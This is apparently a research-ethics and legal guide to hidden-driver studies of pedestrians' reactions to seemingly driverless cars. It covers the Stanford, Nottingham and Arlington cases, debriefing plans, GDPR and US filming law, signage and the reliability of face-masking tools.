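The American Psychological Association has since produced a revised text, dated December 2024, so a team should check which version is in force.

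Pedestrians may expect strangers to watch them, but they don't expect strangers to stage what happens, so neither code's rule on observation settles the matter. The American rule on filming, reprinted in Defiance College's *Institutional Review Board Materials*, is stricter. It lets psychologists film without prior consent if they are only observing natural behaviour in public and don't expect to use the recording in a way that could identify or harm anyone. If the study involves deception, they can instead ask during the debriefing for consent to use the recording. A hidden-driver study isn't purely natural observation, and people who walk on aren't debriefed. The code also allows psychologists to go without consent where the law or their institution's rules permit it. A waiver from the IRB may therefore cover the footage, but the team should ask the board to confirm this.

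A team can test the British criterion before the main study. On a pilot day, interviewers could explain the whole deception to 30 people and ask whether they object. If three do, the 95% Wilson interval for the share who object is 3% to 26%. Of 500 people who encounter the car in the main study, between about 17 and 128 might then object, even if none complains. The code doesn't set an acceptable number, but a board can judge the proposal better with this figure than with the team's assurance that people enjoy the car.

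### What people learned at Stanford and Nottingham

Stanford's team explained the study only to the 30 people it interviewed, so at least 37 of the 67 people on video never received an explanation. If the interviewees all came from the car park, none of the 18 cyclists at the traffic circle received one.

The interviewers repeated the deception when they asked the 30 interviewees about the missing driver and whether "the fact that the car was autonomous" had influenced people. Rothenbücher and colleagues do not report whether the interviewers then revealed the hidden driver, or how anyone reacted to learning about it.

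The Faculty of Engineering's ethics committee approved the Nottingham study. Roadside staff could describe its purpose in broad terms to anyone who asked, but the team told them not to reveal anything that might bias the survey, such as whether the car was really driverless. The survey gave contact details for people with further questions, although at least 456 of the 520 people on video did not fill it in. Large and colleagues do not describe any later explanation, so possibly none of the 520 learned from the team that someone had been driving.

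The Nottingham team had a good reason to keep the driver secret while the study was running, because students who found out on the first day could have told others before the study ended. That reason no longer applied after the last run, and a notice at each crossing that evening would not have affected the results.

Both teams argued that they could film people without telling them because the sites were open to the public. That argument supports the filming but not the deception, which needs its own justification.

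### The van in Arlington

In August 2017, Ford and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute sent a van around Arlington, Virginia, with its driver disguised as a seat. Ford (2017) reported that the van's cameras covered every direction during more than 150 hours and about 1,800 miles of driving. A light bar on the windscreen signalled that the van was driving itself, about to yield or about to move off. The signals came on more than 1,650 times, or about 11 times an hour. Ford did not report how many people saw them.

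The team prepared for the driving by testing the van for several months, first in controlled areas, then in quiet ones and finally in a city, according to a statement by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (2017). Andy Schaudt, the project director, drove in the costume for about 20 hours. He told Vice that magnets held the suit together, so that it would come off if the driver leaned forward, and that no shift lasted more than three hours.

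The public did not know about the study. On the evening of Thursday 3 August, the local news site ARLnow saw the van pass more than half a dozen times with apparently nobody in the front. Its report, *SPOTTED* (2017), said that spokespeople for the county, its police, the state transport department and the Federal Highway Administration had no immediate knowledge of any such test. The two road agencies had recently announced that Virginia Tech would test automated vehicles on several major roads, but had not mentioned these streets. The institute's spokeswoman declined to comment.

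Without an explanation, people guessed at what the van was. Business Insider's *The story of the mysterious DC area driverless car* says its journalists considered whether it was part of a secret programme by a technology company or a government contractor. ARLnow's *Four Years Ago Today* recalls that many people wondered whether a van could now drive itself safely around a crowded district.

The following Monday, Adam Tuss, a television reporter for NBC Washington, found the van and saw arms and legs inside. NHPR's *Car Seat Camouflage* (2017) replayed a recording of him asking, "Brother, who are you? What are you doing?" The driver did not answer. ARLnow reported that after the van ran a red light, someone called the police, who could not find it. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *‘Driverless’ van spotted outside of D.C., but was it really driverless?* (2017), citing the television station,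 reported that the driver had apparently run the light to get away from the news car.

In its statement, published the same day, the institute acknowledged that the seating area made the driver "less visible". It added that Virginia Tech's IRB approved all the institute's studies and that Arlington County officials had helped plan this one. According to UPI (2017), the police and the state transport department told reporters they had not known about the van. These accounts can all be true, since the officials who helped plan the study may not have told the police or the county's own press office.

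Even after the discovery, a spokesperson would not tell reporters whether the person in the costume was driving or only there as a backup, NDTV reported. The study continued until 31 August, according to Vice. Ford explained the study in full on 13 September, more than five weeks after Tuss looked through the window.

Schaudt told Vice that his team had seen no harm or safety concerns, and that only the reporter had pursued the van. He was judging his own study, and his account is hard to reconcile with the report that the van ran a red light. A driver who feels obliged to protect the disguise may take risks to escape attention, so the driver needs standing permission to pull over and explain. Before the first run, the team should brief the road authority and the council's press office as well as warning the police, and have a truthful statement ready.

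The publicity probably affected the results too. The Associated Press and other national outlets covered the story, so some people who met the van after 7 August would have known it had a driver. The researchers would need to analyse encounters before and after that date separately.

### Whether the knowledge justifies the deception

Supporters of these studies argue that the results could save lives. Rothenbücher and colleagues cite 4,743 pedestrian deaths on US roads in 2012, or 14% of all traffic deaths there. A confusing display on thousands of automated taxis could lead to many more injuries than a careful study would.

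But none of the studies described so far measured injuries or deaths prevented. A board should judge each proposal by the question it could answer and whether anyone is likely to use the answer. Deception is easier to justify in a study of a display that a manufacturer is about to fit than in another demonstration that people cross in front of an empty-looking car. It is harder to justify if the team could watch real driverless taxis instead, and it is unjustified if the results stay private. The Virginia Tech institute promised to publish its findings, and a board can make such a promise a condition of approval.

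Passers-by, however, lose the chance to refuse, and a hidden-driver study leads them to decide about their own safety based on false information. Defenders can correctly reply that pedestrians never choose which cars they meet, and that companies test automated vehicles among them without asking. But someone who meets a real automated taxi at least learns something true about such taxis.

One Stanford pedestrian said that the risk of crossing had been "higher than I realized because nobody is behind the wheel", but then took comfort in thinking that a car without a driver makes no human errors. Both reactions rested on the false belief that the car had no driver. The comfort may be more dangerous, because a careful human driver has given this person a reason to trust automated cars that may behave quite differently.

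The few reports of fright are mild. Some Stanford interviewees felt uncomfortable or kept an eye on the car as they crossed. Schaudt said that people in Arlington mostly stopped to look or took out their phones. However, researchers hear less from people who hurry away, and nobody asked the motorists behind the van whether it had distracted them.

Deliberately ambiguous driving has the weakest justification. Automated vehicles may well hesitate or start again at the wrong moment, and designers need to know how pedestrians respond. But the second day at Stanford produced too few unusual reactions to guide a design. Researchers can study these errors in VR, where nobody can be hit. A board should refuse to let a team test such driving on passers-by, even with a skilled driver, because someone who jumps back in surprise can fall or step into the path of a bicycle.

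An ethics board can reasonably approve a study in which the car drives cautiously and always gives way, if three conditions are met. The research question must depend on people not knowing about the study, the team must have already tried the safer methods, and the people who were deceived must have a realistic chance of finding out afterwards.

### A debriefing plan for people who walk on

Most people who meet the car will not stop, so the explanation has to reach them later.

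| When | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Before the first run | Prepares a web page, notices and a press statement, and sets up a phone number and an e-mail address |
| During the study | Tells everyone who stops, after the last question, that a person was driving, and offers a card to people in a hurry |
| If someone discovers the driver | Confirms it at once, and publishes the web page early if the story spreads |
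| On the evening of the last run | Publishes the web page and puts up notices at every site |
| For the next two weeks | Keeps the notices up, answers questions and deletes footage on request |
| Afterwards | Reports all complaints, deletions and incidents to the ethics board |

The cards should give the web address and the date on which the full explanation will appear. Interviewers can ask people to keep the secret until then, but should not press them. Notices for cyclists belong at bicycle racks, where people have time to read. On a campus, the team can also e-mail students and staff. In a town, it should contact the local newspaper and radio station, since people who passed through only once will not see a notice at the crossing.

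The notice has to correct the false belief in its first lines, with a photograph of the car and its driver out of costume. It could read:

> Between 3 and 5 March, a researcher hidden in a costume shaped like a car seat drove a car here so that it seemed to have no driver. We wanted to learn how people react to cars that seem to drive themselves. We did not tell you beforehand because that would have changed how you reacted. The researcher stopped the car, so this is not evidence that self-driving cars will stop for you. We filmed people near the car. You can contact us by 19 March to ask questions, complain or have your images deleted.

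Below this, the notice should give the phone number and the e-mail address. It should also give a separate contact at the ethics board, because someone angry with the researchers may not want to complain to them. The web page can add who paid for the study, what the cameras recorded and, later, what the team found.

To find the footage someone wants deleted, the team can ask for the time, the place and a description of the person's clothes, without demanding a photograph or proof of identity. It therefore has to keep the unblurred video securely until the deadline for deletion requests has passed, and blur it afterwards.

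The team should also check whether the plan worked. A week after the notices go up, an interviewer could ask 50 people at the crossing whether they remember the car and, if so, who was driving it. If most of those who remember it still think it had no driver, the team should move the notices, contact the newspaper again and extend the deadline for deleting footage.

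## Finding the legal basis for filming people in the street

A European research team can have a valid ethics approval and still film people unlawfully. An ethics board that waives consent lets the team involve people in research without asking them first, but it doesn't decide whether the team may record and keep pictures of them. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs that question, and the UK has its own version of the same law. The United States has no general equivalent.

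### Two kinds of consent

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, distinguishes consent to take part in research from consent to data processing in its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). The first protects people's dignity and integrity, while the second is one of six legal grounds on which an organisation may use personal data. Someone who signs a research consent form has therefore not necessarily given valid consent under the GDPR. A team can ask for both on one form if people can clearly tell the two requests apart.

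Consent to data processing is rarely a workable legal basis for filming passers-by, because it requires a clear action by someone who knows what they are agreeing to, and walking past a sign doesn't count. A team should keep this kind of consent for interviews and for publishing recognisable images, and find another legal basis for filming the street.

### When street footage is personal data

Personal data is information about someone who can be identified, even if the team doesn't know their name. The EU Court of Justice applied this to street footage in the *Ryneš* case (C-212/13). František Ryneš had put up a camera after attacks on his house, and it filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the house opposite. *The Data Protection Directive applies to a video recording* (2014), the court's press release, reports that data-protection law covered the recording. The judgment treats a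 recognisable image of a person as personal data and holds that filming a public space falls outside the exemption for "purely personal or household" activity. Woods (2014), in *Bringing data protection home*, noted that the ruling could apply to more than fixed cameras.

People are easy to recognise on a campus, where the assistant analysing the video may know them. Number plates can identify people too. The GDPR still applies to the original recording even if faces are blurred later. The blurred copy can fall outside it only if nobody can reasonably work out who is in it.

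Biometric data is a narrower category. It results from technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics that allows or confirms their unique identification.

| What the team does with the video | How the GDPR treats the result |
|---|---|
| Estimates which way a pedestrian's head is turned | Not biometric data, if the measurements can't identify the person |
| Measures walking speed or stride length | The same |
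| Turns a face or gait into a template to recognise the person another day | Biometric data, which the team may not use without a special exception |
| Records that a pedestrian used a wheelchair | Probably health data, which also needs a special exception |

The special exceptions include explicit consent and national laws that permit research. A team that wants to know who has encountered the car before should therefore ask people instead of using face recognition.

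### Who is responsible and on what ground

The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the controller and is responsible for complying with the GDPR. According to the EDPB, this is normally the university or institute, not the individual researcher. A carmaker that helps write the research protocol may be a joint controller even if it never sees the footage, but paying for the study doesn't by itself make it one. A company that blurs faces on the team's instructions is a processor and needs a contract with the controller.

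The controller can usually choose between two legal grounds for filming. The first is a task in the public interest, which must have a basis in EU or national law. The EDPB includes Finland's Data Protection Act and Sweden's law on higher education among its examples of such laws. The second is legitimate interests, which can cover commercial research, but public authorities cannot use it when performing their tasks. A public university will therefore usually rely on the first ground and a private institute on the second.

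### A balancing test for one study

To rely on legitimate interests, a controller has to show that its purpose is legitimate, that it needs the data, and that the interests of the people filmed do not outweigh its own.

Suppose a private institute hides a driver in a car that always gives way. It wants to know whether a display on the bonnet makes pedestrians look at the car sooner and wait for less time. The car passes one crossing for three hours a day over three days, and the institute expects to film about 900 people. Its balancing test could look like this:

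| Question | The institute's answer |
|---|---|
| What is the interest? | To learn whether the display helps pedestrians, and to publish the result whatever it is |
| Is filming necessary? | Observers can't time short glances accurately. The team needs to see heads turn, so it will record faces. It doesn't need sound, a rear camera or footage from the rest of the route |
| What do people expect? | To be seen, and perhaps caught on a dashboard camera, but not to have researchers analyse their reactions to a staged car |
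| What could harm them? | Someone could recognise a person who wanted to keep their visit private, or a clip of a frightened pedestrian could leak. Some of those filmed will be children |
| What protects them beyond the legal minimum? | Independent ethical review, deletion on request without a reason, and no runs when children are travelling to or from school |
| What is the result? | The institute may film, provided it also gives the notice that the law requires |

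The EDPB accepts that genuine research often carries significant weight in this test. But it counts safeguards in the controller's favour only if they go beyond what the GDPR requires. The institute therefore gets credit for deleting footage without requiring people to give a reason, but not for its signs about the filming.

The hardest question to answer is what people expect. Secret filming, or a 360-degree camera that also records people nowhere near the crossing, could reverse the result.

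### Research safeguards and the impact assessment

Article 89 of the GDPR requires safeguards for research, whichever legal ground the team uses. The team must work with anonymous data if that is enough for its purpose. If it isn't, the team should replace identifying details with codes where it can, and use directly identifiable data only where strictly necessary. The institute needs recognisable video until someone has timed the glances. After that, it needs only an encounter number, the state of the display and the times for its analysis.

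Article 35 requires a data-protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. One of its examples is large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public area. Filming 900 people at one crossing may not be large-scale, but EDPB-endorsed guidelines list nine warning signs, and a study with two of them generally needs an assessment. This study involves systematic monitoring and the filming of children, who count as vulnerable, so the institute should do an assessment.

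The assessment has to describe the filming, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. If the institute has a data protection officer, it must ask the officer for advice. If the risk remains high despite the measures, the institute must consult the regulator before it films anyone.

The EDPB also wants researchers to consider risks to rights other than privacy, and any harm the research itself could cause. In a hidden-driver study, a pedestrian could wrongly learn to trust driverless cars.

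### The rights to object and to erasure

Under either legal ground, a person can object to the use of their data for reasons related to their own situation. The controller must then stop using the data unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or that the research is necessary for a task in the public interest.

A controller may refuse to erase research data if erasing it would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The EDPB reads this narrowly and considers a refusal easier to justify when the sample is small and each person matters to the result. Losing one person's data out of 900 would hardly affect the study, so the institute should delete the video. It can keep that person's waiting time if nobody can link the figure to them.

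### Whether people must know at the time of filming

People can't object to being filmed if they don't know about it. When the team has to tell them depends on which of two GDPR articles applies.

| | Article 13 | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data come from | The person | Another source |
| When the controller must inform people | When it collects the data | Usually within a month |
| Main exceptions | The person already has the information | These include disproportionate effort and serious harm to the research |

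A team that wants to reveal its study only afterwards would prefer Article 14 to apply. The team might argue that passers-by don't give it data, because the camera records them.

A Stockholm transport company made a similar argument about its ticket inspectors' body cameras in case C-422/24. The cameras ran continuously and overwrote the footage unless an inspector saved it (Pingen, *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport*, 2026). *CJEU delivers preliminary ruling on obligation to provide information* (A&O Shearman, 2026) puts the delay before overwriting at one minute. Sweden's regulator fined the company, partly for giving passengers too little information. The company replied that it had collected the data indirectly.

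In December 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that observing someone counts as collecting data directly from that person, even if they do nothing and don't knowingly provide anything, according to its press release, *GDPR* (2025). Article 14 of the GDPR applies when the controller gets the data from another source.

*Ryneš* had left some doubt about this. It mentioned the forerunner of the exceptions in Article 14 among the rules that could protect a camera owner's interests. But the court had been asked only whether the household exemption applied, not when the owner had to inform people.

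The formal ruling in C-422/24, reproduced on EUR-Lex, covers only body cameras worn by ticket inspectors. A camera on a car, by contrast, may film people 30 metres away who never speak to the team. But the court's reasoning depends on the source of the data, which in both cases is the person filmed. The regulators' general guidelines on transparency also put camera observation under Article 13. *Cameras just became a transparency problem*, a law firm's commentary on eh.at, concludes that the ruling reaches beyond body cameras and leaves no room for the Article 14 exceptions. A team should therefore treat a camera on a moving car as falling under Article 13.

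### What this means for a study that reveals itself afterwards

The EDPB's research guidelines accept "covert research", in which researchers don't inform people individually because doing so would bias the results. The guidelines base this on Article 14, so it could help a team that obtains existing footage from a city's traffic cameras, but not one that films people itself.

The EDPB also applies Article 14 to new data that researchers derive from data they have collected. The exception might therefore cover a note that a pedestrian hesitated, but it would not cover the video the note came from.

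National law is little help. Article 89 of the GDPR lets countries limit several rights for research, but not the right to notice under Article 13. Article 85 requires countries to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, including academic expression, and Sweden has a broad exemption on this basis. It is uncertain how far such exemptions cover collecting data as well as publishing results.

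In most of the EU, then, a team can't secretly film recognisable people and tell them afterwards, but it can still hide the driver. Article 13 of the GDPR requires the team to give people information about the data, such as who is filming, why, on what legal ground, how long they will keep the footage and what rights people have. A notice can truthfully say that an institute is filming how pedestrians respond to a vehicle without mentioning who is driving. It must not claim that the car drives itself, because the GDPR also requires fair and transparent processing. The court allows the most important information to appear on a sign and the rest somewhere easily accessible.

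Signs about filming may make people more careful or more curious. If the signs are up during every run, they should have little effect on a comparison between two displays, but they may change how many people wait. If that would ruin the study, observers can count crossings without noting anything that identifies people, or the team can use a camera whose resolution is too low to recognise anyone. Recording clear video and blurring it the same evening doesn't remove the duty to inform people, since even automatic overwriting did not exempt the Stockholm company from it.

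Under the GDPR, filming in a place open to the public, as the Stanford and Nottingham teams did, doesn't remove the duty to inform people.

### What the EU may change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and GDPR* explains that one amendment would change the definition of personal data, so that data would fall outside the GDPR for any holder that could not reasonably identify the person concerned. An institute with footage of strangers might then have argued that the law didn't apply to it.

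The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, opposed this change. It announced its negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October 2026. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that this position keeps the existing definition.

Another amendment would have mattered even more to hidden-driver teams. The Commission wanted to exempt researchers from giving notice under Article 13 if doing so would seriously impair their research, provided they took protective measures such as making the information public. This could have allowed many teams to film people before explaining the study.

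The Council of the EU's June 2026 draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, limits the exemption to further processing by the same controller. A university could use the exemption to study footage from its own security cameras, but not to film people specifically for a study.

None of these amendments was law in late October 2026, so a team planning a study now has to follow the current rules. The European Parliament had not settled its position. In June, a joint draft from two of its committees largely kept the safeguards on people's data rights and automated decision-making that an earlier text had proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

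The EDPB's research guidelines may change too. The board adopted a version for public consultation on 15 April 2026, and the consultation ran until 25 June, according to Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026). A team that cites the guidelines should check for a final version.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR's structure after leaving the EU, and has since amended it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Most of the Act's data-protection changes took effect on 5 February 2026. For a hidden-driver study, these matter most:

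- Scientific research includes any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, whether or not it is commercial.
- Research safeguards now appear in Articles 84A to 84D instead of Article 89. They rule out processing that is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress.
- Some "recognised" legitimate interests no longer need a balancing test, but research is not among them.
- A new research exception to Article 13 applies if notice is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but it covers only the further use of data already collected.
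- Since June 2026, controllers have had to acknowledge data-protection complaints within 30 days.

UK courts don't have to follow C-422/24, because the EU court decided it after Brexit, but they may take it into account. The relevant wording is the same in UK and EU law, so a British team should also assume it has to inform people at the time of filming.

The UK has an exemption for academic publication in Schedule 2 of the Data Protection Act 2018. It can remove the duty to give notice if the team is working towards publication and reasonably believes that publishing would be in the public interest and that giving notice would be incompatible with its academic purpose. A hidden-driver team would struggle to show that incompatibility if a sign could mention the filming without revealing the driver. The case is stronger where knowing about the camera would itself spoil the results, but a team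 should get its data protection officer's written view before relying on the exemption.

### The United States

In the United States, people may generally film whatever is visible from a public street, and no general federal law requires them to post a notice. On private land, including many campuses, the owner can set conditions. Research-ethics rules apply separately.

Recording speech is riskier than filming. Federal wiretap law allows a recording if one party agrees, but when a microphone on the car picks up two strangers talking, neither has agreed. The law protects them only if they could justifiably expect that nobody was intercepting their conversation, which is less likely on a busy pavement. Some states are stricter. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, and Massachusetts broadly prohibits secret recordings, even of conversations in public.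 A team should switch off every outside microphone and ask before recording an interview.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private organisation to inform people in writing and get a written release before collecting the kinds of biometric data it lists, which include scans of face geometry. Ordinary photographs are exempt, and gait isn't on the list. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. If software scanned 900 faces without permission, the institute could face claims of $900,000 for negligence alone.

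Software that only estimates where people are looking may fall outside the Act. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Act doesn't cover face data that can't identify anyone. The Act exempts state universities. It also exempts financial institutions covered by a federal privacy law, and federal courts have dismissed claims against private universities on that ground, because universities that offer student loans count as such institutions. A carmaker or software company working with a university can't assume that it is exempt too.

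### The same study in three places

Suppose the private institute from the balancing test runs its study in an EU country, in England and in Illinois.

| Question | EU | England | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What allows the institute to film? | Legitimate interests, with a balancing test | The same | No specific legal ground needed on a public street |
| Must it tell people at the time? | Yes, under Article 13 | Yes, unless the academic exemption applies | Not for silent video |
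| Should it do an impact assessment? | Yes | Yes | The law doesn't require one |
| Can it reveal the driver after the last run? | Yes, if the notice about filming is truthful | The same | Yes, if the ethics board agrees |
| Can software estimate where people look? | Yes, if the output can't identify anyone | The same | Probably, on the same condition |
| Can it recognise returning pedestrians by their faces? | Only with explicit consent or under a national research law | Only with explicit consent or under the research condition in UK law | Only with a written release |
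| Can it record passers-by talking? | It has no need to, and some countries, such as Germany, make secretly recording private speech a crime | It has no need to | Secretly recording a private conversation requires everyone's consent |
| Must it delete footage on request? | Usually | Usually | No general duty, but it must keep any promise it makes |

Illinois law would let the institute film without signs, but the institute should put up the same signs there as in the other country. Otherwise, if pedestrians in Illinois behave differently, the institute won't know whether the cause is the country or the signs.

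## Putting up signs and handling the footage

A filming notice has to let people decide whether to walk past the camera, without revealing who is driving the car. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* divide such a notice into two layers. The first is a short sign that people can read before they enter the filmed area, and the second is the full text that the law requires, on a web page and on paper.

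### Wording the notice

The sign should give the responsible organisation, the purpose of the filming, a mention of people's rights, and where to find the full notice. It should also include anything that might surprise people, such as how long the team will keep the video or who else will receive it. If the sign mentions neither, people are entitled to assume that the team is only watching live video.

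A hidden driver would surprise people too. A team can reasonably leave this off the sign because it concerns the car and not what happens to the pictures, but the sign must not disguise the purpose of the filming. Someone who reads "traffic survey" would not expect researchers to replay their reaction to a particular car. The sign could read:

> **Filming for research, 3–5 March, 11 am to 2 pm**
>
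> Example University is filming this crossing from a vehicle and from the pavement to study how people respond to the vehicle. We do not record sound. By 30 April we will delete all video in which people are recognisable, unless they agree to let us keep it.
>
> You can object to being filmed, ask to see your images or have them deleted, or complain. You can do this by speaking to a researcher in a yellow vest or phoning our data protection officer on the number below.
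>
> You can get full details by scanning the code, visiting the web address below, or asking for a paper copy at the library desk.

Naming a body such as the "Automated Driving Laboratory" on the sign can give the study away by suggesting that the car is automated. The responsible body is normally the university, so the sign can truthfully name that instead. The web address also shouldn't contain a word like "driverless".

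The full text adds the legal ground for filming, who will receive the video and how to complain to the regulator. People should be able to read it without walking through the filmed area. In it, the team can also promise to give a fuller account of the study on the evening of the last run, when they reveal the driver.

### Where to put the notice

| Place | Who sees it in time | Effect on the study |
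|---|---|---|
| On the car | Few people, because the car is already filming them | Draws attention to the car |
| On every path to the site | Most people who read signs | The same in every condition if the signs stay up |
| On staff in high-visibility vests | People who pass close to them | May make people feel that someone is in charge of safety |
| In local media or campus e-mails beforehand | Regular users of the site, but few visitors | May start rumours about the car before the first run |

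A sign on the car can't tell bystanders everything they need to know about the filming. Someone with normal eyesight can comfortably read letters three centimetres high from about 10 metres. A car at 20 mph covers that distance in 1.1 seconds, which is enough time to read four or five words.

Leaving the signs off a test car can still lead to a fine. *1,1 Millionen Euro Bußgeld gegen Volkswagen*, a 2022 press release from LfD Niedersachsen, the data-protection regulator of Lower Saxony, announced a €1.1 million fine against Volkswagen for violations during research drives. According to Orrick's *EU Enforcement Update* (2022), Austrian police had stopped a test car near Salzburg in 2019 because they noticed its unusual attachments. Its cameras were recording the surrounding traffic, but someone had forgotten to put on the signs with a camera symbol. The missing signs were one of four violations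 behind the fine.

A team should put the main signs at eye level on every path to the crossing, too far from the cameras for them to record a recognisable face. The car needs only a camera symbol, the university's name and a short web address. Announcements in local media can give the dates and place of filming without describing the car.

Under the EDPB's guidelines, a team filming a public place must normally be able to stop filming a person as soon as that person objects. Staff can take objections on the spot, which a sign can't, so a spotter needs a radio link to whoever controls the cameras. Staff who offer people a code for the survey, as at Nottingham, can also carry one for the full privacy notice.

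### Whether people read the signs

The Stanford and Nottingham teams, which ran the best-documented hidden-driver studies, did not tell passers-by about the cameras, so their studies provide no evidence on whether people read signs about filming or behave differently because of them. Chen, Thaqi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Video Anonymization*, used signs to tell visitors about filming in the Belvedere Museum in Vienna, but they included the signs as an ethical safeguard and did not test their effect.

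Many people will probably miss the signs. More than half of the Nottingham respondents who had been waiting to cross overlooked the lit display on the car, and a printed sign is easier to miss. A team can find out how many people noticed the signs by asking at the end of each interview, "Did you see any notices on your way here?"

The team can test whether the signs change behaviour. Observers count by hand how many people wait on days with the signs up and on days with the signs down and the cameras off. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% in the share who wait, the team would need about 680 people in each condition, and more if many of them walk in groups.

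### Recording less

A team that only wants to know whether people wait could manage with one camera instead of Stanford's four. *SoK*, a review of video anonymisation (Amar, Moured and colleagues, 2026), points out that each extra view makes people easier to identify. If software masks a face in one view but misses it in another, anyone with both recordings can match the masked person to the visible face.

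Lower resolution protects people further. *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (Buettner, Azer and Flohr, 2026) cites evidence that people do no better than chance at recognising unfamiliar faces when the eyes are 10 pixels apart, which makes the face about 25 pixels wide. With a 90-degree lens, a face shrinks to that width at about 6 metres if the image is 1,920 pixels wide, and at about 12 metres if it is 3,840 pixels wide. Friends and software may still recognise the person at that size. Zooming in captures fewer people but makes each face larger, so a team that does this should also reduce the resolution.

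A camera on the car also films long stretches of road between crossings, and nobody will analyse that footage. The camera could overwrite it automatically, as the Stockholm ticket inspectors' cameras did. The researcher in the back would save a clip only when the car meets someone at a crossing. The team should switch off the microphones on all the cameras, including those inside the car.

### Storing and deleting

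Many small action cameras can't encrypt their memory cards. After each session, the team should copy the video to an encrypted drive, check the copy and wipe the card. Only the people who code the video need access, and the system should log each time they open a file. Insiders may misuse footage too. Amar and colleagues mention 2023 reports that former Tesla employees had shared private recordings from customers' cars.

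Signed consent forms belong on a different system from the video, so that a thief who gets only the video sees people's faces but doesn't get their names. Someone who doesn't code the footage should control the forms, which can carry an encounter number instead of a description of the person.

Under the EDPB's guidelines, operators should delete most security footage within a few days and need stronger reasons to keep it beyond 72 hours. Researchers can have such reasons, but the reason differs for each kind of material.

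| Material | When to delete it |
|---|---|
| Video from between the crossings | The same evening, if the camera hasn't already overwritten it |
| Unmasked video of encounters | When coders have finished and checked their work and the deadline for deletion requests has passed |
| Masked working copy | When the analysis no longer needs it |
| Consent forms | When the team no longer holds the data or images they cover |
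| Coded results that can't identify anyone | No need to delete them |

The team can mask a working copy early, as long as it locks away the original for deletion requests.

When someone asks for a copy of their images, the team can ask what time they passed, to within about an hour. The team should mask everyone else in the clip before handing it over, and answer the request within a month. When someone asks for deletion, the team has to remove the clip from the original, the working copy and every backup. Under the guidelines, footage also counts as erased if the team blurs it irreversibly.

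### How often masking fails

Suppose a face is visible for 150 frames, or five seconds of video at 30 frames per second, and the software has a 99% chance of masking it correctly in each frame. If errors are independent, the chance that the face is masked in every frame is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22%. The chance that at least one frame exposes it is therefore about 78%.

Real errors cluster in time. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) explains that a detector's results at nearby moments are highly correlated because they depend on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. The paper is about tracking vehicles, but a pedestrian's hood or a patch of deep shade can also affect detection for many frames. The table shows the effect of clustering for 900 people who are each visible for 150 frames. In every row, the software misses 1% of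 the frames.

| How the errors fall | People exposed | How long each is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | About 700 | About two frames |
| In runs of 15 frames | About 86 | About half a second |
| On the same faces throughout | 9 | Five seconds |

When missed detections cluster on the same faces, fewer people are exposed, but for much longer. *RoboCap-10k* (2026), which describes a video dataset for training robots, links detections of the same face over time, so that a face missed in one frame is still masked using the frames around it. This removes most errors in the first row of the table but none in the last, because a face that the software never detects has no detections to link. The faces in that dataset are often distorted or seen from above, and the best detector tested found only 69.8% of the smallest ones, which were 24 to 32 pixels across.

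Buettner and colleagues tested five masking tools on two sets of images from public roads, one from their own recordings and one from PP4AV, a public collection of driving images. They counted a face or number plate as protected if the tool covered at least 80% of the box annotators had drawn around it.

| Tool | Faces, own recordings | Faces, PP4AV | Plates, own recordings | Plates, PP4AV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
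| FM-Anonymize (the team's own) | 97.1% | 97.8% | 93.4% | 95.5% |
| UrbanAnonymizer | 93.7% | 82.1% | 73.0% | 87.9% |
| deface | 96.6% | 15.9% | Faces only | Faces only |
| EgoBlur, default setting | 42.7% | 1.7% | 40.7% | 13.0% |
| Autoware anonymizer | 10.6% | 2.7% | 34.9% | 34.5% |

The very low face scores on PP4AV are partly due to its annotators drawing boxes around the whole head. The tool deface located 84.8% of those faces but usually covered too little of the head to count. The comparison on the team's own recordings favours FM-Anonymize because the team chose its settings on those recordings. Even so, scores on the same pictures ranged from 10.6% to 97.1%, so any team has to test a tool on its own footage before relying on it.

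The best masking tool needs about three seconds per frame on a powerful graphics card. At that speed, the 130 minutes of video analysed at Nottingham would take about eight days to mask if recorded at 30 frames per second. A team that wants to mask its footage the same evening needs a faster tool or fewer frames.

### Checking the masks

A pedestrian crossing in front of the car is side-on to its camera much of the time, and some face-blurring tools work poorly on faces seen from the side. *EgoEMS* (2025), a dataset of emergency medical work, used a second method after EgoBlur, because EgoBlur could miss side-on and partly hidden faces. People then checked every video.

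A second detector can direct the checkers to likely errors. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) ran one on 100,000 samples from a large collection of web images. It flagged faces in 1,445 images where the first detector had found none, and a manual check confirmed a human face in 59% of them. The missed faces differed systematically from the detected ones, possibly because of demographic bias in the detector. Checkers should therefore record who the software misses, in case it repeatedly exposes certain groups, such as people with darker skin or head coverings.

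Checking a sample isn't enough before publication. If a checker looks at 300 people and finds no exposed face, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or nine people in 900. Watching 130 minutes of video at half speed takes less than four and a half hours, so a team can realistically check all of it.

### Recognising people after masking

Buettner and colleagues also tested whether face-recognition software could match a masked face to the original picture. In their own recordings, the software correctly matched 9 of 225 faces (4.0%) after strong blurring and about half of them after light blurring.

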